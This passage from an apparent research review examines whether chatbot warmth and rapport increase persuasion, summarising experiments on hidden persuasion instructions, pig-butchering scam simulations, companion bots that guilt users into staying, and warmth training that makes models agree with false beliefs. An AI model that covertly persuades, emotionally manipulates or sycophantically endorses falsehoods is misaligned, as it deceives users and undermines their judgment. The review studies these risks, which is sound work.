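About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants from the fundraising experiment a new £1 bonus and the same choice. The original conversation no longer had a detectable effect. By contrast, the AI's effect on opinions was much smaller after five to ten months but still detectable. The fundraising conversation may have influenced one decision without making people more generous towards the charity in general.

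### Warmth and real requests

*AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes a simulation of "pig butchering", a scam in which the fraudster builds a relationship with the victim before asking for money. People trusted the chatbot more than they trusted human scammers, and did what it asked more often. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of warmth, because the chatbot may also have written faster or made fewer mistakes.

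Effects in paid studies may not carry over to ordinary life either. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuading people in the real world on the scale that experiments suggest. One obstacle is that few people choose to spend ten minutes with a chatbot designed to get something from them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues similarly suggest that anyone trying to get people to act may find it harder to start and sustain a conversation than to choose the right strategy.

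Warmth might help most by keeping people in the conversation long enough to hear the request. If a friendly opening doubled the number who stayed, it could win more signatures even if it didn't make those who would have stayed anyway more likely to sign.

None of these experiments counted real signatures or donations while varying the chatbot's concern for the listener and keeping its arguments and request the same. The flood-barrier experiment came closest and found no clear effect on decisions, but the chatbot's warmth was mostly praise and the decisions were hypothetical. A test with real petitions would need roughly 2,000 to 2,500 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a 4-point difference in signing. It should also report results for existing supporters separately, because a chatbot is most likely to move them to act.

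## Does a longer relationship make a model more persuasive?

Rapport takes time to build, but most of the trials described so far gave people only a few minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot. Someone who has confided in the same chatbot every evening for a year might respond differently when it offers an opinion.

*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) argues that influence can build up over repeated exposure, and that an AI system could use its rapport with someone to persuade her more effectively. *Technological folie à deux*, an article about chatbots and mental health, suggests that an emotional bond may be the main thing that stops people from judging a chatbot's replies dispassionately. Both ideas are plausible, but neither source tests them. The results Gausen presents come from separate studies of persuasion and of relationships, so they don't show whether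 a relationship makes a model more persuasive.

Closeness doesn't always take weeks to develop. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people took part in a text version of "Fast Friends", a procedure in which strangers exchange increasingly personal information. In emotionally engaging conversations, participants felt closer to the AI than to human partners, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human. People may take longer to feel close to a chatbot when they know it is one.

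Longer use also changes things other than closeness. People hear more arguments, and they learn how the chatbot talks and how often it is wrong. A study that only extends the exposure can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of closeness.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who already knew it. By email, they invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot platform built for the study, with web search and voice features like those of commercial products. For four weeks, participants used it for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

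The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups for eight weeks, and paid them for each week that they had at least ten conversations. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. When a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, money or automation, the chatbot was supposed to slip in one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation. A control group of 1,106 used the same chatbot without these instructions.

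The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey they had one conversation about basic income with a separate chatbot that openly challenged their view.

| Shift towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Attitude, on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
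| Support as a yes-or-no vote, in percentage points (95% interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The average effect of hidden persuasion is unlikely to exceed 0.069 standard deviations, the upper end of its interval. That is about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale, or a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. The measured effect was statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which checks for an effect only in the expected direction.

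Hidden persuasion had little effect partly because it rarely happened. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks, the subject had come up for only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention.

Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who received an argument. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who received one by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected nobody else, the effect on those people was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, with an upper limit of 0.14. This is still well below the effect of an open conversation, so the rarity of arguments can't be the whole explanation. The arguments were also brief, as the sentences that named basic income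 totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Influence did not appear to accumulate, either with more arguments or from week to week. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings encountered more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Seven weekly surveys showed no detectable effect and no clear upward trend.

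### What the field experiment says about rapport

Velez and colleagues did not vary how warm the chatbot was. They also had no comparison group that received the hidden arguments without the four weeks of prior use, so the experiment can't show how much familiarity added to the chatbot's persuasiveness.

They did measure trust in the platform before the persuasion began. The effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted it and 0.021 among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .38). Judging from that p-value, the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.13, so trust might multiply the effect of hidden persuasion or make no difference. Trust also isn't the same as rapport, since people can trust a search engine without feeling connected to it.

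The chatbot in the final survey was new to the participants, yet it shifted their views about ten times as much as the one they had used for weeks. This isn't a fair test of familiarity, because the survey chatbot spent a whole conversation on the subject, but it does suggest that a sustained argument persuades people more than familiarity does.

The familiar chatbot could persuade people when they discussed the relevant subject. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with it. They instructed it to argue to some participants that social media is good for mental health, "the way a thoughtful, well-read friend would", while others got a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared by the end of the study.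 The friendly manner was combined with one-sided evidence, so we can't tell whether the manner contributed to the effect.

A company that uses people's attachment to a chatbot to persuade them may also weaken that attachment. Compared with the control group, people who received hidden persuasion were slightly more likely to say that the platform felt biased or was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations on each measure, although their trust in it did not fall.

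### When people get to know a persuader

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's influence declined within a single quiz. In the main experiment, 708 people answered ten two-choice questions while chatting with a persuader, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet for half of them and another participant for the rest. Before each question, the persuader was randomly told to push either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were pushing.

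Quiz takers chose the answer Claude was pushing 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's advantage was larger for wrong answers (46% against 35%) than for right ones (89% against 85%). But Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the humans did not. Liu and colleagues link the decline to people discovering that the AI was unreliable.

The human persuaders had instructions to push wrong answers just as often, so bad advice alone doesn't explain why only Claude lost influence. Claude had more influence to lose, and it also misled people more often, which may have made them more wary. It also expressed more conviction, and wrong advice may damage a persuader's credibility more when it is given confidently.

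This is evidence that people can learn to discount what a model says, but ten questions in one sitting is too brief to be much of a relationship. Claude also argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so it was reasonable for people to trust it less as they went on. A companion that usually gives good advice, or mostly discusses matters with no right answer, might not lose influence in the same way.

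### Daily conversations

Regular everyday contact with AI seems to make it feel more caring. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), Ho, Hu and colleagues asked university students in Singapore to chat with ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes every evening for five days. The students also kept a journal for five evenings, and the researchers randomised which task came first. The 52 students who completed the study rated AI as more empathetic and more lifelike after the chats than after the journaling.

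The study asked about well-being, such as loneliness, sleep and self-esteem (which was higher after journaling), but the only beliefs it measured were attitudes to AI. The students' general attitudes to AI did not change, although a pleasant week with a chatbot might be expected to improve them. ChatGPT had no position to argue for, so the study can't show whether seeming more empathetic made it more persuasive.

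*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) reports much larger changes among active users. Their perceived attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points and their perception of its empathy by 26. These are also changes in how people feel about AI, and they don't show whether people adopted its views.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring influence. They analysed data from 992 people who discussed relationship problems with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. With each session, people felt closer to the model (by 0.19 standard deviations) and reported taking up more of its advice (by 0.08). But people also found the model more competent and useful each day, so they may have taken more advice because it seemed good rather than because they felt close to the model. The study also had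 no comparison group of people who had only one session.

The experiment did vary how much the model knew about people. One group's model received summaries of their previous conversations, another's received a profile based on a survey, and a third group's model started afresh each day. People didn't feel closer to a model that knew more about them. After the first session, both groups with a personalised model reported following less of its advice than the third group did. The researchers suggest that people may have found it presumptuous for the model to know so much about them so soon. But the model that relied on previous conversations had none to use in the first session, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off instead.

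### Models that seek a relationship

Like the experiments above, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) extended contact with a chatbot, but it also varied how much the chatbot tried to form a bond. The researchers made five versions of a Llama model by adjusting its internal activity, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmer versions went well beyond expressing empathy. They also joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences, and showed interest in the user.

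The researchers recruited 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom, who each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half debated British policy. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
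| Seeing the AI as more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling that the AI understood them | +10.3 |
| Feeling sad when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Relying on the AI for advice or information | +2.7 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |

The relationship-seeking versions clearly increased attachment, but their effect on reliance was small, and people found them no more helpful. Attachment was highest with the moderately relationship-seeking version and lower with the most intense one.

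The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Across all versions, people felt less understood each week but became sadder about conversations ending. Rapport should therefore become less persuasive over the month if it works by making people feel understood, but more persuasive if it works by making them reluctant to disappoint a companion.

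The relationship-seeking versions did change one belief about the world. After four weeks, people who had talked to them were 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI is actually conscious. In a separate trial with 1,506 people, a single session made no detectable difference to this belief a month later. But a chatbot that simulates emotions and claims to have had experiences gives people direct reasons to think it is conscious, so the result doesn't show that attachment would make them accept its opinions on unrelated subjects.

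Kirk and colleagues also collected data on how the AI influenced people on unrelated topics. In the policy debates, the AI argued for one side, and people rated their support for the policy before and after. Each week, participants also discussed moral dilemmas with the AI, and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. In the 2025 paper, the researchers leave the results for a separate manuscript. Those results would be the most direct evidence yet on whether a model that seeks a relationship becomes more persuasive over time.

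Even those results could be hard to interpret, because steering the model towards relationships also made it more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, in tests that went slightly beyond the range used with participants. A model that tends to agree with people may argue against them less firmly, which could hide some of the persuasive benefit of rapport.

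### People who are already attached

This evidence may mean that influence fades as people learn a model's habits, as it did in the quiz. Or the studies may have mostly missed the most relevant people, those who have chosen a chatbot as a companion and come to depend on it.

The evidence that a model's influence fades over time is weaker than it first appears. In the quiz, the persuader was often wrong, and the eight-week experiment mostly involved brief remarks. Kirk and colleagues observed that people found the AI less engaging over time, but their ratings of its helpfulness stayed stable. In the five-day study of relationship advice, people reported taking more advice over time.

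Influence can also last without much of a relationship. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a persuasive chatbot that tried to shift their judgments and with a control chatbot that didn't. The persuasive chatbot changed their judgments, and the effect was larger two weeks later, although people liked both chatbots equally. The sample is small, but the result suggests that lasting influence may not be a sign of attachment.

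The second reading is right about who has taken part. A third of the people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, but only 4% had done so daily, or about 80 people spread over five versions of the model. Researchers had assigned and paid the others to talk to a chatbot, which is a poor substitute for a companion someone has chosen.

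Research on companion apps has a similar gap. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines how people respond when a chatbot answers a goodbye with messages such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" Its randomised experiment measures a real choice, whether to end the conversation, but the participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Guilt or curiosity could keep them talking a little longer without the kind of bond that might lead someone to adopt a companion's views.

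A chatbot may also influence people over time without arguing for anything. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in total. In one, participants talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, or to no AI. As the title indicates, the sycophantic AI affected how people felt about dealing with other humans. It did so without arguing for that change, so a test that only measures movement towards a position the chatbot defends would miss it.

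Nobody has properly tested users who are attached to a chatbot, so we don't know whether they are easy to persuade. If attachment increases influence, it may matter more for personal decisions than for political opinions. On the platform built by Velez and colleagues, only 0.3% of conversations concerned immigration and 0.04% abortion, so even a trusted chatbot would have had few chances to argue about them. People who confide in a companion chatbot, by contrast, choose to talk about subjects such as their health, work and relationships.

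The month-long trial offers some support for this. Discussing emotional rather than political topics raised reliance on the AI by 8.6 points, about three times as much as the relationship-seeking style did. The gap between the two kinds of topic also grew, from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Personal problems invite more advice than policy debates do, so the higher reliance doesn't prove that the AI became more persuasive. It does suggest that the topic of conversation affects people's reliance on a chatbot more than the chatbot's warmth does.

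## Can warmth be separated from influence in training?

A company that builds a companion chatbot may want to make it kinder without giving it more influence over what people believe. Warmth and influence would be separable if training could make people rate a model as warmer without changing how persuasive it is, how accurate it is, or how often it agrees with false beliefs. Accuracy and agreement count because a model can mislead people without arguing for anything, by making mistakes or by failing to correct theirs.

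No experiment seems to have measured all of these outcomes in the same model. Training studies have mostly measured accuracy and agreement, while persuasion studies have mostly used prompts to change a model's tone.

### Five models retrained to be warm

In the most prominent study of warmth training, published in *Nature* in April 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models on chatbot replies that GPT-4o had rewritten in a warmer style. The models ranged from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o. The replies came from 1,617 conversations donated by ChatGPT users, an even mix of factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice, refusals and other requests. The researchers included refusals to avoid teaching the models to stop refusing harmful requests.

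An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) includes the instructions GPT-4o was given for rewriting the messages. It had to make them sound as if they came from someone's "closest and most supportive friend". It also had to validate feelings, offer reassurance and use "we", while preserving every fact and adding little length. The instructions did not ask it to agree with the user.

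The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to produce the example replies. To measure warmth, they used an older model, GPT-2, to calculate how much more probable a reply was after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer than the originals.

The original and warmth-trained versions of each model answered 1,625 questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine, and disinformation such as conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia, with an average increase of 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst-affected models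 and conditions.

The researchers also asked the same questions with an extra sentence about the user's feelings, her relationship with the model, or the stakes. In other versions, the user suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
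| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap by 60%, while anger and happiness made no clear difference, so emotional language in general doesn't explain the effect. People often soften hard truths for a friend who is struggling, and models may have learned to do the same from human writing. This is a problem for companion chatbots because people may turn to them when they are sad.

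Only about 4 points of the 11-point gap for wrong beliefs reflect greater sycophancy. In that analysis, the warm models already made 6.8 points more errors when the user expressed neither a belief nor an emotion.

*Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) gives an example in which a user suggests that Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replies that Hitler killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model proposes to explore "this intriguing piece of history together" and claims that declassified documents support the idea.

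### What the cold models rule out

Any further training can make a model worse at things it could already do. To test whether this explained the warm models' errors, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models (Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on cold versions of the same conversations, with direct, concise and unemotional replies. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower. They consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons.

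The choice of conversations, or simply retraining in a new style, is therefore unlikely to have caused the damage. This conclusion is stronger because, according to the earlier version of the paper, the researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any fact that GPT-4o dropped while adding warmth should be missing from the cold replies too.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, so they hadn't simply become less capable. The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.

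The comparison shows that warm training is worse than cold training, but cold training is not a neutral control. Training a model to be direct might make it more accurate, which could hide general damage from the retraining. A neutral control would have to use ChatGPT's original replies, without any rewriting.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a control for the effect of training without added warmth. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, with either the original replies or warm ones. On tests of misconceptions, trivia and medicine, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 points after training on the warm ones. They attribute the drop mainly to a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, rather than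 to warmth.

This is a serious challenge to the *Nature* study, but not a close replication. Shi and colleagues trained their models on about ten times as many conversations, which could do more general damage. Their models also had only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than any of the three models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be cold. Two of Shi and colleagues' three tests were multiple-choice, whereas the *Nature* study asked for answers in the model's own words, which leave more room to hedge or humour the user.

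Both findings could be right if retraining itself causes most of the damage in small, heavily trained models and warmth causes most of it in large, lightly trained ones. Someone could test this by training Llama-70b on the original replies to the same 1,617 conversations and asking it the same open-ended questions.

The reply from Shi and colleagues provides little evidence about whether warmth makes models agree with users more. On their sycophancy test, the models gave the sycophantic answer 94% to 96% of the time before any retraining, so warmth could barely raise that rate.

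Shi and colleagues also cast doubt on the GPT-2 measure of warmth. They had people rate pairs of replies for empathy, and the measure identified the more empathetic reply only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. But some pairs differed only subtly, and in others one reply was much shorter. The human ratings in the *Nature* study are better evidence that its retrained models seemed warmer.

### From agreement to belief

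These studies measured models' output but didn't measure what people come to believe. Warmth could do less harm than the error rates suggest, because people may notice a chatbot's mistakes or not care enough to remember them. But it could also do more harm, because it may make people accept more of the errors, as it did in the quiz experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

Suppose warmth training raises a chatbot's share of wrong answers from 20% to 27%, and its friendlier tone raises the share of wrong answers people accept from 50% to 60%. People would then accept a wrong answer to about 16% of their questions instead of 10%. Measuring only how often the chatbot is wrong, or only how often people accept its wrong answers, would miss part of this increase.

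Agreement might also entrench beliefs that people already hold. If a warm model confirms what someone thinks, she may trust it more and become more certain that she is right. *Bytes of a Feather* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) tested part of this process. In the study, 1,000 people in the United Kingdom talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5 for three to five minutes about one of five topics, such as whether space exploration is a worthwhile investment. The chatbot was randomly assigned to take either side and to act either extroverted or introverted.

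People rated a chatbot as warmer, more trustworthy, more competent and more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but their opinions moved further toward the chatbot's when it disagreed with them. People's ratings of how persuasive a chatbot is are therefore a poor guide to how much it changes their minds.

The result doesn't show that agreement is harmless, though. Someone who already holds a strong view has little room to move further in the same direction. People who give extreme answers also tend to give milder ones when asked again, which would look like movement towards a chatbot that disagrees, and the study had no control group to correct for this. Agreement might also entrench beliefs by making people more certain or more resistant to later counterarguments, but the study measured neither. So there is good evidence that agreement raises trust, but not that this trust entrenches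 beliefs.

In the same experiment, people rated the extroverted chatbot as warmer than the introverted one (3.42 against 3.03 on a five-point scale), but the two moved opinions by almost the same amount (0.198 and 0.200 points). This is encouraging because the change in manner made the chatbot seem warmer without making it detectably more persuasive. But extroversion isn't empathy, and the change came from a prompt, so a model trained to be caring might behave differently.

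### Does training for persuasion make a model warmer?

Warmth and influence could also be linked in the other direction. If warm replies change more minds, training a model to persuade might make its replies warmer without anyone intending it.

In the British trials, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one this reward model scored highest.

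This selection added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two open Llama models. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to matter much.

In the Llama models, selection also added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The extra claims probably don't explain most of the 2.32-point gain. Across prompts, the researchers found a gain of 0.30 points per claim, so 1.15 extra claims would account for about 0.35 points.

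The selected replies must have differed from the rejected ones in other ways. They may have been warmer, made clearer arguments, or answered objections better. Hackenburg and colleagues report how selection affected claims and accuracy, but not how it affected warmth. If they kept the rejected replies, they could find out by rating both sets for expressed empathy, without recruiting new participants.

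In the same study, supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points but had no detectable effect on persuasion. Training can therefore change accuracy without changing influence, which gives some reason to hope it can do the same with warmth.

### Teaching a model to disagree kindly

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. In everyday conversation, warm people often avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns to sound warm may also learn to agree. Examples of people correcting others kindly could teach it to stay warm while disagreeing.

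Suppose the woman in the earlier example wrongly believes the driving charge has no exemptions. A suitable training reply would be: "I can see why that would worry you, but carers who drive a patient to hospital are exempt."

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested a related idea on four small models. They rewrote users' messages to sound sceptical and blunt, and paired them with warm, calming replies. The resulting models were warmer than the originals and better at resisting harmful requests. When the researchers rewrote only the users' messages, the models became safer but mostly no warmer, so the calming replies were needed to get both improvements.

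This result is promising, but it concerns harmful requests rather than false beliefs, and scores on a general knowledge test fell modestly. The safe replies were also not always honest. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to torture someone, and the model answers that it isn't quite sure what the user means and invites more detail. A model that handled misconceptions this way would neither endorse nor correct them.

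Shi and colleagues matched the tone to the subject instead. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled their tests. The replies were direct on mathematics, logic and law, professional on medicine and safety, firm on questions that invite sycophancy, and warm only on emotional support. For comparison, they also trained models on the same questions with only warm replies.

The models with varied tones scored 7 to 29 points higher than the uniformly warm models on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. But the uniformly warm models received the highest empathy scores in 17 of 18 comparisons. Varying the tone partly avoids the conflict between warmth and honesty by making the model less warm where accuracy matters most, so it doesn't fully resolve it. It also works less well when a message mixes subjects,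 as when a tired carer asks a factual question about a road charge.

The uniformly warm models' accuracy on misconceptions, trivia and medicine stayed within 3 points of the original models', but their honesty scores fell by 9 to 23 points. Warmth may look separable from accuracy here partly because the training didn't make the models much warmer. On a test of counselling replies, two of the three improved by 0.14 and 0.09 points, and the third got worse. Warm training on the larger set of conversations had improved the same two models by 0.81 and 0.94 points.

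### Separate rewards for tone and accuracy

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out many replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. What it learns depends on what the score includes. *Echo-N1* (2025), a project to train companion models, uses this formula:

total reward = empathy reward + human-likeness reward

It doesn't directly reward accuracy, so a comforting falsehood could score as well as a comforting truth. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) examines a similar risk. In its training set-up, another AI model plays 500 users, and the reward is the user's emotional state at the end of the conversation. If a simulated user secretly wants validation, a model can earn a high reward by telling her she did nothing wrong.

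Warm replies don't have to endorse what the user did. The paper also looks at replies to people who ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. Of 52 warm replies that also named the person's fault, judges labelled only 7 as endorsing what the person had done. Models can produce warm replies that name a fault without endorsing it, so developers need to reward such replies in training.

A general reward for quality may not be enough to keep a model honest when it is trained for empathy. In a preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a model with a reward for empathy, plus smaller terms for length and response quality. The model became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts. This was a single training run, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

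Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy jointly. In the simplest version, a developer chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

reward = *w* × warmth + (1 − *w*) × accuracy

In a made-up example, three replies to someone with a false belief are scored for warmth and accuracy. A comforting falsehood gets 0.9 for warmth and 0 for accuracy, a kind correction gets 0.8 and 1, and a blunt correction gets 0.2 and 1. With equal weights, their rewards are 0.45, 0.90 and 0.60, so the kind correction gets the highest reward. The falsehood earns more than the kind correction only if the weight on warmth, *w*, is above about 0.91, with accuracy weighted 1 − *w*.

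Real training is harder because the system that scores accuracy will make mistakes, and many questions, such as whether a driving charge is fair, have no correct answer to check against. Training can also reinforce kind corrections only if the model already produces some on its own.

Developers can check in advance how much two rewards conflict. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) counts how often two reward models score the same reply in a pair higher. Agreement of 100% means no conflict, and 50% is what chance would produce. For two goals in summarising text, agreement was about 44%, which suggests only a mild conflict. For dialogue, the goals conflicted enough that improving one usually made the other worse. The same check on a warmth reward and an accuracy reward would show how often the warmer reply is also the more accurate one.

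Even a perfect accuracy reward would not control the persuasive effect of warmth, because a warm model might still persuade people more with true statements. In principle, a developer could use the reward model built by Hackenburg and colleagues to limit persuasion instead of increasing it. The reward model would predict how much a warm reply and a neutral reply with the same arguments would each change someone's belief, and training would penalise any extra change from the warm reply. No one seems to have tried this, and a reward model trained on political arguments might predict poorly in conversations about grief or loneliness.

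### Steering along internal directions

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To find a direction for warmth, researchers run the model on warm and cold examples, average the activations for each set, and subtract the cold average from the warm one. Adding a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model writes makes its replies warmer, and subtracting it makes them colder.

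This technique, called activation steering, has trouble changing one trait without changing another when their directions are similar. If the directions for warmth and sycophancy had a cosine of 0.5 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), moving the model one unit toward warmth would also move it half a unit toward sycophancy.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to solve this problem by changing coordinates so that each trait has its own axis. They could then set the model's position on one axis without moving it along the other. The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means more of the trait.

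| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Both, with ordinary directions | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, with separate axes | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Reducing sycophancy also removed more than half of the model's warmth. Adding a push towards warmth recovered little of the loss with ordinary directions, but nearly half with separate axes. The final model was much less sycophantic than the original, but it still wasn't as warm. Adding warmth alone didn't increase sycophancy, though sycophancy was already at 85 and had little room to rise.

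Part of the difficulty may be that sycophancy is several behaviours. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found separate internal directions for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement. They could strengthen or weaken each without affecting the others. If this holds generally, a developer could suppress false agreement without suppressing kind words.

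*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a steering direction meant to reduce sycophancy and found that it reduced agreement with correct statements as much as sycophantic agreement, so a model steered this way would disagree more often without being more accurate. The model represented the two kinds of agreement differently, but the steering direction, a simple difference between averages, didn't capture the distinction.

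Internal representations also vary between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the directions that represent sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions. They were closely aligned in a Gemma model (a cosine of 0.84) but almost unrelated in a Llama model (−0.11). A method that removes both kinds of sycophancy in one model may therefore miss one of them in another.

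*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) extracts directions for different mechanisms of empathy and concludes that empathy has more than one axis. Developers might therefore be able to strengthen a model's signs of understanding without making it more soothing, which could matter if soothing is what leads to false agreement. But these steering studies tested models rather than people, so they don't show whether a steered model would be less persuasive.

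### What happens in released models

Developers have published little evidence on this question, and none seems to have published a comparison of how persuasive a model was before and after it was made warmer. Rocher and colleagues note that OpenAI and some other companies have reversed changes that made their chatbots more likely to agree with users, after public concern. OpenAI's reversal involved an update to GPT-4o's personality. This shows that a change in personality can cause problems in a commercial product, but it does not show that warmth was responsible.

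The closest test by outside researchers is Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training. The version from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. Ordinary product development increased persuasion more than the researchers' own reward model did. OpenAI doesn't disclose its post-training in enough detail to show whether a change in warmth contributed.

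More recent models still have trouble combining warmth with candour. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 conversations that invite sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserves some validation. With an ordinary system prompt, the models were often sycophantic, but seven of the eight withheld deserved validation in at most 5.5% of cases.

A prompt telling the models to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic. But across the full set of conversations, seven became significantly more likely to withhold validation, and about half of the new failures were severe. The wording of the prompt made some difference. In a smaller test with four models, a short accuracy prompt caused this problem in three, and a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth caused it in two.

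## What do current tests of persuasion and manipulation capture?

A company that makes its chatbot warmer may want to check before release whether the change also made the chatbot more influential. Developers and researchers already test models for persuasion and manipulation. These tests differ in what they measure, but few cover rapport.

| What the test observes | Question it answers | Treatment of rapport |
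|---|---|---|
| Willingness | Will the model try to persuade or manipulate? | Mostly ignored |
| Text | How often do replies contain certain features? | Scored in tests of empathy, ignored in Google DeepMind's test of manipulation |
| A simulated listener | Does a model playing a person change its mind? | Mostly ignored |
| Real people | Do people change their beliefs or behaviour? | Varied in some research trials, ignored in Google DeepMind's |

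### Will the model try?

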